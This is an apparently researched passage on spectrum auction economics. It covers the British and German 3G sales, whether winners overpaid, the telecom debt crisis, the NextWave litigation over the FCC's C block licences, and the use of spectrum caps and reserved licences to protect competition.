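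By round 145, as RCR Wireless reported at the time, six companies were still competing for five licences. They were the four incumbents, the Canadian company TIW and NTL Mobile, a joint venture of France Telecom and a British cable operator. NTL Mobile then dropped out, and the small licences sold for just over £4 billion each.

This looks something like a winner's curse. The incumbents were likely to win, so the second-keenest of nine entrants set the price, and most of the other entrants had dropped out by half that price. But a company can drop out because it has run out of money or has fewer customers to sell 3G to, even if it thinks just as highly of the technology.

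The later valuation of the licence reserved for an entrant is also hard to reconcile with a winner's curse. TIW won the licence for £4.385 billion. Within months Hutchison, which had been working with TIW, bought the business together with the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo and the Dutch company KPN. The deal valued the licence at £6 billion, 37 percent more than TIW had paid. If TIW had won only because it was the most optimistic bidder, it should have struggled to find buyers at a profit.

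The incumbents had another reason to bid high. The National Audit Office noted that their existing businesses were expected to lose value if they failed to win. Suppose a licence would bring an incumbent £100 million in new profit and protect £40 million of its existing profit. The incumbent would gain by paying £120 million, even though the new service alone would never earn that back. Vodafone outbid BT for the largest licence open to incumbents, paying £5.964 billion, and BT then took a smaller one for £4.03 billion. Kay thought BT had understood Vodafone's position and forced it to pay so much.

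The bids are puzzling. Britain sold large and small licences at the same time, so each company's choices indicate how much extra it would pay for a large one. If a large licence is worth £1 billion more to a company than a small one, the company should bid on the large one when the price gap is less than £1 billion, and on a small one otherwise. Börgers and Dustmann (2005), in *Strange Bids*, found that several companies strayed far from this pattern. How much more some of them valued a large licence seemed to change dramatically during the auction, and Börgers and Dustmann could find no compelling explanation.

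Companies may have revised their estimates of what the licences were worth as they watched their rivals bid, as bidders should when they are all unsure of a common value. *Rationalizing the UMTS Spectrum Bids* (2002) considers this, along with the possibility that a licence's value depended on who else won one. It finds only weak evidence for some of these explanations. The bids therefore don't establish that any company suffered a winner's curse, but they also give little reason to think that companies were correcting for it as auction theory recommends.

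Interviews suggest that rivals' bids did matter. Bidders told the National Audit Office that seeing others bid high made them more confident about doing the same, and the seven weeks of bidding gave them time to get larger budgets from their boards and banks. Watching rivals stay in seems to have made the remaining bidders in Britain bolder, whereas the optimist in the worked example becomes more cautious as rivals leave. Bidding more boldly because rivals stay in is reasonable if each rival has done its own research, but much less so if they are all relying on the same forecasts.

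### What the stock market thought

An event study can test whether winners overpaid by the standards of the day. The researcher uses the way a company's shares normally move with the wider market to predict how they should have moved around the date of the sale, then treats the difference between the actual and predicted movements as the effect of the news. If investors think a company has paid £4 billion for a licence worth £3 billion, its shares should be worth about £1 billion less in total than predicted.

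In *Pot of gold or winner's curse?*, Cable, Henley and Holland (2002) compared bidders' share returns around the British spectrum auction with normal returns, which they estimated using three statistical methods. Some winners' shares rose on the day and others fell, as did the losers'. As a group, the winners suffered no lasting fall. The researchers found no systematic evidence of a winner's curse, and no case for regulators to treat the winners leniently on the grounds that they had overpaid.

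Mackley (2008), in *European 3G auctions*, disagreed, at least about the short term. He compared the German auction with Sweden's beauty contest, where the licences were nearly free. If auctions caused winners to overpay, the German winners' shares should have fallen and the Swedish winners' shares should have risen. After the German sale, the winners' shares fell sharply relative to the losers', and the gap was widest after five to eight days, but it had closed after about 20 days. In his longer account, Mackley sees much the same pattern in the British results.

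This is thin evidence. A company that has wasted €2 billion is still €2 billion poorer three weeks later, so the gap should have lasted. The figures for individual companies also vary too much to measure the value of a licence. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom each paid about €8.4 billion in Germany. On Mackley's estimates, Vodafone's shareholders lost about €11.5 billion in a day on the news, more than the whole price of the licence, while Deutsche Telekom's shareholders gained about €4 billion. His significance tests don't settle the matter either, because they imply that he could measure a month's abnormal return to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, which isn't possible with shares that often move several percent in a day.

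In Sweden, the winners had paid almost nothing for their licences, yet their shares barely moved over the following month. Sweden is a small market, so the effect of a licence there might be hard to detect in the share price of a company the size of Vodafone. But Mackley suspects that by December 2000 investors were already losing faith in 3G.

Event studies also cannot show whether the price was sensible, because they compare what a company paid with what investors thought the licence was worth at the time. If investors were as carried away as the bidders, an event study will find no overpayment. The method can still help separate a winner's curse from a shared bubble. Basili and Fontini (2003) tried to value the British licences independently by treating each one as an option to build a network, and concluded that the government had received slightly less than the licences were worth. Mackley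 reasonably asks why their valuation should be any better than the bidders' own.

### The collapse in value

The British auction took place when telecom shares were at an all-time peak. By the Danish sale in September 2001, the European telecom index had lost more than two-thirds of its value. Whalley (2002), in *Change Within the Mobile Communications Market*, reports that shares in Sonera fell from €97 in March 2000 to €3.30 in October 2001. France Telecom and Vodafone each lost more than half their value after July 2000. So did Nokia and Lucent, which made network equipment and had not bought licences. They had some stake in the auctions because they hoped to sell to the winners, but the fall in their shares suggests that investors had become more pessimistic about the whole industry.

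Companies then started to admit that their licences were worth less than they had paid. In November 2002 the German entrant MobilCom wrote off €9.9 billion on its 3G licence, and most of the loss fell on its partner France Telecom. MobilCom later sold its 3G equipment to a competitor for €20 million and gave the licence back, but received none of the compensation it asked for.

A write-off shows that a company now expects to earn less than it once did, but not that it should have known this when it bid. With oil leases, researchers can average over many tracts, because a dry well on one tract is weak evidence about the next. If buyers lose money across hundreds of tracts, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Mackley points out that this method doesn't work for 3G. All the licences depended on the same technology and much the same customers, so they did well or badly together, and researchers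 in effect have only one observation.

Other companies gave up licences that had cost them little or nothing. Sonera returned its Norwegian licence after its partner pulled out, because Sonera decided that building a network alone would be too expensive. Orange withdrew from Sweden, where it had paid only a nominal fee. The licences required these companies to build networks that they no longer expected to pay for themselves, so high auction prices can't explain the withdrawals.

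France's beauty contest provides even better evidence. The two companies that accepted the original fee did not have to outbid anyone, so they could not have won by being more optimistic than a rival. Yet the fee soon looked so excessive that the government cut it sharply.

The size of the collapse also suggests a shared mistake. Britain raised €650 a head in April 2000, and by the 2001 auctions analysts expected about €50, a thirteenfold fall. A winner's curse is too small to explain that. Even if the estimates in the worked example ranged from 0 to 200, thirteen naive bidders would pay an average of 114 for five licences, or 160 if the four incumbents were certain to win. The curse may have raised the British price somewhat, particularly for the entrants, but most of the loss came from expectations that the winners shared with their rivals, banks and shareholders.

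Those expectations may have been reasonable at the time. Spread over the 20 years of the licences, the British price of £22.5 billion comes to a little under £2 billion a year, at the 6 percent real interest rate the National Audit Office used to convert the proceeds into an annual charge. Britain had 40 million mobile phones, so to cover that charge the winners needed about £4 a month in extra profit from each one, after paying for the new networks. Mobile use was growing fast, and DoCoMo's early internet service was popular in Japan. In 2001 Hans Snook, the former head of Orange, still predicted that "people will think that the prices we paid were conservative".

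On the other hand, nobody had yet launched a 3G service when the British companies bid, and the sale raised fifteen times what the advisers had expected a year earlier. Little new evidence had emerged in that year about what people would pay to use the internet on a phone. The biggest change was in telecom and internet share prices, which the National Audit Office thought had inflated the bids. That looks more like a bubble than a well-judged bet that went wrong, though this is much easier to say in hindsight.

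Later prices don't settle the question either. Britain's sale of 4G frequencies in 2013 raised £2.3 billion, about a tenth of the 3G total and £1.2 billion less than the Treasury had counted on, according to City A.M.'s *Another sort of Dutch auction from wary mobile firms*. But the frequencies were different, and by then operators already had spectrum they could use for mobile data. Telefónica gave up on its own German 3G venture, then paid about €24 billion for the mobile operator O2, which held 3G licences in Britain and Germany. That price also covered millions of customers and working networks, without which a 3G licence had turned out to be worth very little.

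## Did licence fees cause the telecom debt crisis, and what happened when winners could not pay?

In May 2001 BT announced that its net debt had risen in a year from £8.7 billion to £27.9 billion. During that time it had bought 3G licences in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. The European Commission's *Towards the Full Roll-Out of Third Generation Mobile Communications* (2002) put total spending on licences at some €110 billion and described it as a contributor to the industry's debts, but "only one among several factors". Phone companies had also spent enormous sums buying one another.

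### What the companies borrowed for

BT's *Restructure Proposals* (2001) names licences, new internet networks and acquisitions as causes of the increase in its debt. It does not say how much each one cost, but other figures allow a rough split. BT's British licence cost £4.03 billion, and its German one, held through its subsidiary Viag Interkom, cost about €8.4 billion (£5.1 billion at the exchange rate of the time). Together they equal a third of BT's debt and nearly half of the year's increase. Based on Whalley's figures, BT also paid the Norwegian company Telenor and the German utility E.ON about £6.4 billion for their stakes in Viag Interkom and an Irish operator. It spent another £5.0 billion on equipment and networks, but could pay for much of that without borrowing because its fixed-line business alone earned £5.8 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

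If the British and German licences had been free, BT would still have owed about £18.7 billion, more than twice as much as the year before.

Acquisitions accounted for even more of France Telecom's debt, which was about €61 billion. Its biggest purchase was the British mobile operator Orange. Gregson, in *European carriers search new financial avenues*, put the price at €50 billion, nearly half of what all the 3G licences in the European Union cost. Orange's British licence had cost just over £4 billion, or about €6.7 billion.

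The table shows the same rough calculation for other companies. For all but MobilCom, the calculation treats the full price of the licences as borrowed, which probably overstates the licences' share. For MobilCom, it includes only the €4.7 billion bank loan that helped to pay for the licence.

| Company | Debt at or near its peak | Licences as a share of debt | Other large causes |
|---|---|---|---|
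| BT | £27.9 billion | About 33% | Buying out partners in Germany and Ireland |
| France Telecom | €61 billion | About 12% | Orange and other acquisitions |
| Deutsche Telekom | Just over €60 billion | About 25% | Mobile operators in Britain and the United States |
| KPN | About €22 billion | About 33% | The German operator E-Plus |
| Sonera | More than €5.4 billion | Up to 67% | Stakes in foreign mobile companies |
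| MobilCom | Nearly €7 billion | About 67% | Early network costs and operating losses |

Licence fees equalled a little under a quarter of the combined debt of the four largest companies. They were a much heavier burden on small companies. Sonera paid about €3.6 billion for its share of a single German licence, and Whalley regards the company's 3G licences as the root of its financial problems.

Companies paid high prices for other mobile operators for much the same reason that they bid high for licences. They expected people to spend a great deal on mobile internet. BT's *Final Results* for the year to March 2001 included a £3 billion write-down on its acquisition of Viag Interkom. If the German government had given its licences away, Viag's owners could probably have asked a higher price for the company.

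### How the debts became a crisis

Telecom companies had found it easy to borrow in 2000. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, reported that they arranged $252 billion in international syndicated loans that year, up from $70 billion in 1999. In these loans, several banks lend to a company together. Telecoms' share of this market rose from 6 to 20 percent, according to Institutional Investor's *The 2000 deals of the year*. The figures cover companies worldwide and loans for every purpose, but the whole European licence bill was only about $100 billion.

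Many of the loans lasted 364 days. The companies planned to repay them by issuing bonds, selling assets and floating their mobile businesses on the stock market. France Telecom's finance director described its new debt as "bridge financing". Analysts expected the company's debt to fall from 120 percent of its assets to less than 60 percent by the end of 2001.

This plan depended on share prices staying high. By the spring of 2001, almost €200 billion of bank loans to European telecom companies were due to expire within the year, according to an analyst quoted in Euromoney's *Investors won't pick up cash calls*. France Telecom had floated Orange in February at a much lower value than it had hoped, and the shares fell 6 percent on their first day. The rating agency Moody's concluded that France Telecom would miss its debt target and cut the company's credit rating by two notches. It also cut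 KPN's by two.

A lower rating makes new borrowing more expensive, and some companies had issued bonds whose interest rate rose automatically if their rating fell. Investors who expected higher interest costs then valued the companies' shares less, which made it harder to raise money by selling new shares. KPN and Sonera were in greater danger because their ratings were just above the level at which many large institutions would have had to sell the two companies' bonds.

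BT had intended to sell minority stakes in its mobile and directories businesses. Because share prices were so low, it decided to raise money from its existing shareholders through a rights issue instead. They could buy three new shares for every ten they owned, at 300 pence each, when the market price was 568.5 pence. The issue raised £5.9 billion and was the largest of its kind in British history. On the day BT announced the issue, Moody's cut the company's rating by two notches. Euromoney reported that the cut had galled BT's management.

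BT also stopped paying dividends, which had cost about £1.4 billion a year. By November it had sold its Japanese investments for £3.7 billion, its directories business for about £2 billion and other investments for £1.5 billion, according to BT's *Interim Results*. It then spun off its mobile business to its shareholders. By March 2002 its debt had fallen to £13.7 billion. BT's *Annual Report and Form 20-F 2002* (2002) attributed rising debt in the sector "in large part" to the cost of 3G licences. That explanation suited BT, which had also spent heavily on takeovers and had just written down one of them by £3 billion.

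### How much the fees explain

The BIS thought the licence prices alone would have justified some downgrades. But the agencies cut ratings, and interest rates on telecom debt rose, by more than the licence prices justified, because investors had also become more pessimistic about the companies' future earnings. Standard & Poor's, another rating agency, gave a similar explanation two years later. It blamed expensive purchases of existing mobile operators, the 3G auctions and other debt-funded investment, according to Light Reading's *Standard & Poor's says more conservative financial policies and business strategies are the key* (2003).

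Douglas Alexander, a British minister, told Parliament that the downturn was global and "not limited to countries in which there have been auctions" (Hansard, 2001). His department had run the British auction, so he was not neutral, but he was right that the downturn was global. The American company WorldCom, which had bought no European 3G licence, went bankrupt in July 2002 in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

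The crisis also did less damage outside the industry than regulators had feared. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Review* (2000) warned that banks had lent too much to a single sector. Six months later, the *Review* (2001) described the fall in technology shares as a "natural stress test" that the financial system had so far withstood. Large operators were replacing their short-term loans with longer-term ones, though sometimes at a higher price.

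The licence fees made a serious debt problem considerably worse, but they were not its main cause at the largest companies. They were especially dangerous because they fell due at once. A company short of money could delay building its network, but it had to pay for its licence before earning anything from it. A company that paid for a 20-year licence with a one-year loan then depended on lenders being willing to refinance it the following year.

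### MobilCom

MobilCom shows how much the type of loan mattered. The German company sold phone service to about three million customers over other operators' networks and wanted a network of its own. In August 2000 it bought a 3G licence for about €8.4 billion. France Telecom, which owned 28.5 percent of the company, invested €3.74 billion that year, and banks provided a €4.7 billion bridge loan. Together, these sums almost exactly matched the price of the licence, but MobilCom still had to pay for the network, which IJGlobal's *Crash course* estimated at about €13 billion.

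The bridge loan was due in July 2002. By then MobilCom owed close to €7 billion, and its first-quarter revenue had fallen to €514 million from €729 million a year earlier. It had lost €237 million in 2001 before interest and tax. At 6 percent interest, its debt would have cost another €420 million a year.

MobilCom's founder, Gerhard Schmid, wanted France Telecom to keep investing and to buy his shares. France Telecom was trying to protect its own credit rating and didn't want MobilCom's debt on its books, so it withdrew its support in September 2002. With a national election days away, the German government arranged about €400 million in emergency loans for MobilCom. France Telecom then agreed to take over most of the company's debts, and MobilCom gave up on 3G.

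E-Plus had bought an equivalent licence at the same auction for about the same price. But it already had a network and KPN's backing, and in late 2001 it obtained a seven-year loan of €2.5 billion. Hutchison's British venture had borrowed for three years, so its loan didn't expire until 2004. A banker quoted by IJGlobal thought the lesson was to go back to lending only for fully funded business plans.

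The German treasury lost very little, because it had already received the full €8.4 billion. When an American company failed to pay for its licences in the 1990s, the US government had received only a tenth of the price and spent years trying to get the licences back.

### Does a fee matter once a company has paid it?

Phone companies often argue that high fees lead to higher bills and worse networks. Economists usually reply that a fee already paid shouldn't affect later decisions because it is a sunk cost, meaning the company can't get the money back.

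Suppose an operator has 10 million customers who each pay €30 a month and cost €10 a month to serve. It makes €200 million a month before paying for its licence. If it charged €33, it would lose 1.5 million customers and make €195.5 million. It should therefore charge €30, whether it paid €5 billion for its licence or got it for nothing.

The same reasoning applies to investment. An operator should build a new mast if the mast will earn more than it costs, regardless of what the operator paid for the spectrum.

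One objection is that the argument assumes a company can always borrow for a profitable project. Suppose extending the network to another region costs €100 million and would earn €9 million a year. That is worth doing if the company can borrow at 6 percent, but not at 10 percent. A company with large debts may have to pay the higher rate or may find no lender. The European Commission's *The introduction of Third Generation Mobile Communications in the European Union* (2001) raised this concern, particularly about new entrants, which had no existing customers to provide cash.

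Credit did tighten. In *Funding famine kicking in for would-be 3G operators*, Snee described banks refusing to lend more to telecom companies, while equipment makers lent to their own customers. Nokia provided £460 million for Hutchison's British network and €2 billion for Orange's. BT planned to cut capital spending in its remaining businesses from £3.9 billion to £3.4 billion and to favour projects that paid off quickly. Standard & Poor's credited spending cuts with improving the operators' cash flow, and thought delays to 3G had reduced their risk.

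3G was also late in countries with low licence fees. Spain and Portugal, which had chosen their operators by beauty contest, both postponed their deadlines. In Sweden and Finland, where licences were nearly free, operators met early obligations by building minimal networks, which they used for experiments instead of commercial service. In mid-2002 European customers still couldn't readily buy a 3G phone. Japan also gave its licences away. DoCoMo launched a service there in October 2001 but had only about 106,000 customers by the following April. Technical delays seem to explain much of Europe's slow start, though tight credit may have made it slower.

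Some of the savings were harmless or even useful. BT and Deutsche Telekom's mobile arm agreed to share masts and sites in Germany. BT expected this to save €2 billion over ten years and to let it reach half the population, rather than a quarter, by 2003. In Sweden, two operators planned to build 70 percent of their networks jointly and cut their infrastructure costs by about 30 percent. They had paid almost nothing for their licences, which shows that companies wanted to share networks even when they had no large fee to recover.

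The sunk-cost argument also fails if companies can get some of their money back. France cut its fee after two companies had accepted it, Spain twice changed its annual charges, and Italy considered extending its licences from 15 to 20 years. The Commission advised governments against changing fees after a sale because companies and lenders need predictable terms. Governments also have reason to be firm because bidders who expect help if a licence turns out to be worth less than they paid can afford to bid more, which makes the most optimistic or best-connected company more likely to win.

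A fee charged as a percentage of revenue isn't a sunk cost, because a company pays more when it sells more. France's revised fee of 1 percent of revenue is too small to change prices much, but a 20 percent fee might.

### Do fees make companies collude?

Another objection is that a high fee may change how companies compete. If two operators both owe large sums, each may be more willing to risk raising its price in the hope that the other will follow.

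In *Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Induce Collusion?* (2006), Theo Offerman and Jan Potters tested in the laboratory whether auctioning licences affects prices. Participants acted as firms and set prices after either buying the right to enter the market at auction or receiving it in another way. Average prices were higher after an auction when several firms shared a market, but the auction made no significant difference when there was only one firm.

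If participants had simply added the fee to their prices, monopoly prices should have risen too. Offerman and Potters suggest that the fee made firms more willing to risk a high price, which made them more likely to settle into collusion. A monopolist has no rival to collude with. The effect could be smaller outside a laboratory, because real phone companies have professional pricing departments and a regulator watching them. It could also be larger, because they compete with the same few firms for decades.

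Cross-country studies disagree about the effect on consumers. Park, Lee and Choi, in *Does Spectrum Auctioning Harm Consumers?* (2011), compared 3G licensing across 21 rich countries and found no significant evidence that auctions had harmed consumers. NERA's *Effective Spectrum Pricing* (2017) associated high spectrum costs with more expensive mobile data and poorer networks, and estimated the loss to consumers at $250 billion. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, commissioned the NERA study, and its members would benefit from lower fees.

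It is hard to tell from such comparisons which way the effect runs. Operators bid more in countries where they expect to charge high prices, so fees and phone bills would be related even if fees had no effect on bills. Some governments also push fees up by restricting the supply of spectrum, and the shortage raises operators' costs whatever they paid for their licences. As Bauer wrote when governments were considering discounts and longer payment periods, the debate seemed "driven by instincts rather than serious analysis". Later evidence is better but still doesn't show that a one-off fee by itself raises bills.

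The sunk-cost argument seems to hold reasonably well for the prices a healthy company charges, but it is much weaker for investment by a company that has borrowed nearly all it can.

### The C block: licences on credit

The 1993 law required the FCC to help small businesses, so it reserved one band of mobile spectrum, the C block, for firms below a certain size. The block had one 30 MHz licence in each of 493 markets. Small businesses received a 25 percent discount and had to pay only 10 percent of the price at the start. They could pay the rest over ten years at roughly the government's own borrowing rate, and for the first six years they owed only interest.

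The sale ended in May 1996, with the winners promising to pay about $10 billion. Their bids came to around $40 per head of population after the discount. The large phone companies had paid less than $16 per head for similar licences a year earlier.

The cheap loan accounts for part of this difference. A firm that would otherwise have borrowed at 14 percent was charged 6.5 percent, so it was in effect paying about two-thirds of its bid, or $27 per head. That is still much more than the large companies had paid. NextWave, founded only the year before, promised $4.7 billion for 63 licences and paid about $500 million of it.

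A bidder can reasonably offer more when it may be able to walk away later. Suppose a licence will be worth either 200 or nothing, with equal odds, and nobody will know which for a few years. It is worth 100 on average, so a company that must pay in cash should bid no more than that.

Suppose a company pays 10 percent of its bid as a deposit and can abandon the licence without paying the rest. If it bids *b* and the licence is worth 200, it pays in full and gains 200 − *b*. If the licence is worthless, it loses only its deposit of 0.1*b*. It breaks even when the gain and the loss are equal, so 200 = 1.1*b*, and *b* is about 182.

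| Share paid at the start | Highest break-even bid | Government receives if the licence is worth 200 | Government receives if it is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 133 | 133 | 67 |
| 20% | 167 | 167 | 33 |
| 10% | 182 | 182 | 18 |

The government receives 100 on average in every row, so the high bids in the last row bring it no extra money and only replace a certain payment with an uncertain one. It may receive less on average, because a winner only has to beat the next-highest bidder. If that bidder is a cash buyer that stops at 100, the company buying on credit wins at about that price. The government then receives either 100 or 10, an average of 55.

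When the government sells on credit, the wrong company can also win the licence. Suppose a rival has a cautious plan that would certainly make the licence worth 110. The rival is the better owner, but it drops out at 110, while the gambler can bid up to 182. To make the gambler drop out first, the government would have to demand a deposit of at least 82 percent.

Charles Zheng's *High Bids and Broke Winners* (2001) extends this logic to bidders with different amounts of money. A rich company that defaults can lose its other assets to creditors. A company with little besides its deposit has much less to lose, so it can bid more aggressively. In Zheng's model, the poorest bidder bids highest and is likely to default if the seller's credit is cheap enough, while the richest bidder wins if credit is expensive. A government that offers cheap loans to help small companies may therefore select the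 bidders least able to pay.

This doesn't prove that NextWave planned to default. Its founders may have believed in their forecasts, and the price of mobile spectrum fell after the sale. But the terms rewarded companies that took large risks, and a careful small firm would have struggled to compete with them.

### NextWave in court

The winners needed to borrow again to build their networks, and investors were reluctant to lend to companies that already owed the government so much. In March 1997 the FCC suspended the winners' payments to the government. Pocket Communications and General Wireless, the two largest winners after NextWave, filed for bankruptcy that year. The FCC offered several options, including cancelling debt in exchange for returned licences. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998.

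General Wireless promised about $1.06 billion for its licences but kept them through bankruptcy for $166 million. The court decided that the licences had been worth only that much when the company received them. General Wireless had already paid $106 million, so it owed another $60 million. It later became MetroPCS, a successful mobile operator. A rival that had stopped bidding at $500 million, for example, would have paid the government three times as much as General Wireless did.

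NextWave at first won a similar ruling, but an appeals court overturned it in 1999. In January 2000 the FCC announced that NextWave's licences had been cancelled automatically when the company missed a payment. The FCC then auctioned the spectrum again, mostly to large phone companies or firms connected with them. The auction ended in January 2001 and raised nearly $17 billion, almost all of it for spectrum that had been NextWave's.

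By then NextWave had good reason to want its licences back, because other companies had just offered more than three times the $4.7 billion it had promised for them. In June 2001 another appeals court ruled that the FCC had cancelled the licences illegally. The government, NextWave and the new buyers negotiated a settlement that would have paid NextWave about $6 billion to give up its claim, but Congress didn't approve it in time. Telecom shares were falling, and the buyers soon wanted to withdraw their bids, which the FCC let them do in late 2002.

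The Supreme Court ruled eight to one for NextWave in January 2003. Bankruptcy law forbids the government to revoke a company's licence solely because it hasn't paid a debt that the bankruptcy court could cancel. The FCC argued that it had acted as a regulator, because full payment was a condition of holding a licence. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the law made no exception for an agency with a regulatory motive. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought this put the government in a worse position than an ordinary seller, who can often take back goods that the buyer hasn't paid for.

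NextWave and the FCC settled in 2004. NextWave returned some of its licences, sold others, and gave the government part of the proceeds. Cingular paid $1.4 billion for one group of licences, and Verizon Wireless agreed to buy what remained of the company for about $3 billion. The FCC resold the returned licences in early 2005, in an auction that raised about $2 billion. NextWave had built very little with the spectrum, and much of it had gone unused for eight years.

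In effect, the courts gave NextWave much longer to decide whether its licences were worth paying for, because it didn't have to pay while their value was low and could still keep them when the value rose. In the worked example, a company can afford to bid 182 even though it loses the licence if it stops paying. A company that expects to stop paying and keep the licence can bid more.

The FCC stopped offering instalments to small businesses after the C block auction. Winners now pay in full by the time they receive their licences, before they learn what the licences are worth, which removes most of the option to default. However, a company with a good plan and little cash may be unable to bid.

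A government could instead rent out spectrum one year at a time. A company could still stop paying if the licence proved worthless, but it would then have no right left to dispute, and another company could use the spectrum the following year. The law would have to make clear that the right ends with each paid year, so that a bankruptcy court could not treat non-payment as a debt and let the company keep the licence.

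## Did spectrum auctions leave fewer competitors?

The first large mobile auctions in the United States and Britain added competitors. Mergers then left each country with three national networks by the end of 2025. But auctions can favour large companies. A company that already dominates a market may outbid a newcomer for a licence because it also gains from keeping the newcomer out.

### Why a monopolist can outbid an entrant

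Suppose one operator has a region to itself and earns 100. The government auctions a second licence. If an entrant wins it, the two companies compete, prices fall, and each earns 35, so the licence is worth 35 to the entrant. The monopolist may have little use for the extra frequencies, but it earns 100 if it wins and 35 if it loses, so it would pay up to 65. The entrant stops bidding at 35, and the monopolist wins at about that price.

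Economists call this pre-emptive bidding. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained it in 1982 using a monopolist that patents inventions to keep them from rivals. It works whenever one company alone earns more than two competing companies earn together. In this example, the monopolist would earn 100, while two competitors would earn a combined 70. If competition would save customers more than the 30 it would cost the companies, the region is worse off when the monopolist wins.

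*Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* (Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues, 2011) extends the argument to a monopolist that already owns several licences. If each licence earns P1 under monopoly and P2 under competition, a monopolist with M licences would pay up to P2 + (M + 1)(P1 − P2) for one more. The first term is what an entrant would pay, and the second is the extra profit the monopolist protects on all its licences, including the new one. If P1 is 50 and P2 is 35, a monopolist with one licence would pay up to 65, as in the example, and a monopolist with four would pay up to 110.

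In this model, keeping the monopolist out of the auction costs the government nothing if several similar entrants want the licence, because they bid each other up to 35, which is what the monopolist would have paid. The government may gain, because entrants that would have stayed away from a stronger bidder now take part.

The model leaves out good reasons an incumbent may have for bidding high, such as lower costs because it already owns masts. A regulator sees only the total bid, not how much of it reflects those lower costs and how much reflects the value of keeping a rival out.

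### When pre-emption costs too much

Pre-emption is harder when several incumbents share the benefit. Suppose three operators earn 30 each, and a fourth would reduce everyone's profit to 20. The entrant would pay up to 20 for a licence. Keeping it out would save the incumbents 30 in total but only 10 each, so none of them would outbid the entrant for that reason alone, and each would prefer that another incumbent did.

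The incumbents may still win if they have another use for the spectrum. If the licence would also save one of them 15 on masts, that operator would pay up to 25, including 10 just to keep a competitor out, and would outbid the entrant.

Buying licences to keep rivals out also becomes expensive if new licences keep appearing. Suppose the monopolist in the first example knows the government will sell another licence next year on the same terms. Buying both would cost 70 and leave it with 30, less than the 35 it would earn by letting the entrant in now. Cramton and colleagues think releasing more spectrum, and sooner, may be the most important thing a government can do for competition. Congress has ordered the FCC to make 800 MHz available by 2034, and the next large auction is due by July 2027, according to Broadband Communities' *First FCC spectrum auction in 4 years yields $3.5 billion*.

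Pre-emptive bidding is difficult to detect. The clearest case is probably Germany's 2000 auction, where Deutsche Telekom and Mannesmann tried to push out a smaller bidder by buying a third block of spectrum. They failed, at great expense. Simpler behaviour explains the results of other sales well enough. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) modelled Canada's 2023 spectrum sale by assuming that each company asked for the combination of licences that offered the best value at current prices. The model predicted the outcome well without any strategic bidding. But that doesn't rule out pre-emption, because the value a company puts on a licence may already include the benefit of denying it to a rival.

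### Limits on how much one company may hold

The most direct remedy is a spectrum cap, which limits how much spectrum one operator can hold. Before its first major mobile auctions, the FCC limited each operator to 45 MHz in any one area. Most areas then had two cellular companies with 25 MHz each. The main new licences were for 30 MHz, so a cellular company could not buy one where it already operated, though it could buy one in a neighbouring area. These licences therefore had to go to companies new to the area. Cramton and colleagues count this cap as one of the clear successes.

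The FCC raised the cap to 55 MHz in 2001 and abolished it at the start of 2003, after which it judged each deal separately. A year later Cingular agreed to buy AT&T Wireless, which gave the combined company more than 55 MHz in some areas.

The FCC now looks more closely at any deal that would leave one company with about a third of the usable spectrum in an area, or 385 of 1,123 MHz. The FCC's *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026) emphasises that this threshold is "not a hard cap". The purchase in that case would give AT&T a third or more of the frequencies below 1 GHz, which travel furthest, in areas with 65 percent of the American population. The FCC approved it partly because Verizon and T-Mobile also had plenty of low frequencies. Looking at rivals' holdings is a reasonable way to test whether they can keep up with AT&T, but it is less useful for judging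 whether a new company could still get enough spectrum to start.

A cap can also prevent a useful combination of licences, since some services need a wide band. And a cap works only while the government enforces it. The FCC once sold two satellite radio licences and let each bidder win only one, so that two services would compete, but it later allowed the winners to merge.

### Licences reserved for entrants

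A government can instead reserve a licence for entrants, which guarantees that one of them will win. Suppose it is selling 40 MHz and wants an entrant to get at least 10 MHz. It could reserve 10 MHz, or it could cap each of two incumbents at 15 MHz. The cap also forces the incumbents to split the other 30 MHz evenly, even if one of them needs more. Reserving the 10 MHz avoids that, but the government then has to decide that an entrant is worth having without knowing what the incumbents would have paid for the reserved spectrum.

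Britain's reserved 3G licence is the strongest example in favour of this approach. Hutchison used it to launch the Three network in 2003, and Three competed with the older operators for 22 years. Cramton and colleagues point out that the Netherlands also had five operators after its auction, even though it reserved no licences. However, the Netherlands had five operators before its auction, while Britain had four.

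The result in Canada was more mixed. In 2008 the government auctioned 105 MHz of spectrum and reserved 40 MHz of it for companies other than the three national operators, Bell, Rogers and Telus. The auction raised C$4.25 billion, and every part of the country got at least one new entrant. Hyndman and Parmeter (2011), in *Efficiency or Competition?*, estimated that revenue would have been about 10 percent higher without the reservation. That is roughly C$425 million, or C$13 for each Canadian at the time. If the new competition reduced a typical phone bill by even C$1 a month, customers would have recovered the money in little more than a year.

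Dippon reached almost the opposite conclusion about revenue in *Regulatory Policy Goals and Spectrum Auction Design*. He found that the sale raised 138 percent more than the average prediction, mainly because of the reserved spectrum. Reserving spectrum could raise prices because the three big operators had to compete for what was left. But comparing revenue with a forecast gives weaker evidence, because forecasts of auction revenue are often badly wrong. Dippon also wrote the report for Telus, which had an interest in showing that the rules had made it pay too much.

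The entrants had mixed fortunes. The Montreal Economic Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Bad wireless policy won't die* that the policy wasted public money. Three of the newcomers, Wind, Mobilicity and Public Mobile, had weak business plans and eventually sold to other companies. Three regional cable companies, Videotron, Eastlink and Shaw, also bought reserved licences, and the institute thinks they could have afforded full price. Goldberg, in *Spectrum set-asides*, cites a 2023 paper by Kent Fellows and Jeffrey Church that found a substantial opportunity cost, meaning the reserved spectrum could have done more good elsewhere.

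This criticism is fair when applied to the three start-ups. Telus bought Public Mobile and Rogers bought Mobilicity, so the big operators acquired the customers and spectrum of companies that the government had created to compete with them. But Shaw bought Wind and renamed it Freedom, and when Rogers bought Shaw in 2023, the government ensured that Freedom went to Videotron. Videotron, which had started with reserved licences in Quebec, became the fourth large operator in much of the country 15 years after the auction.

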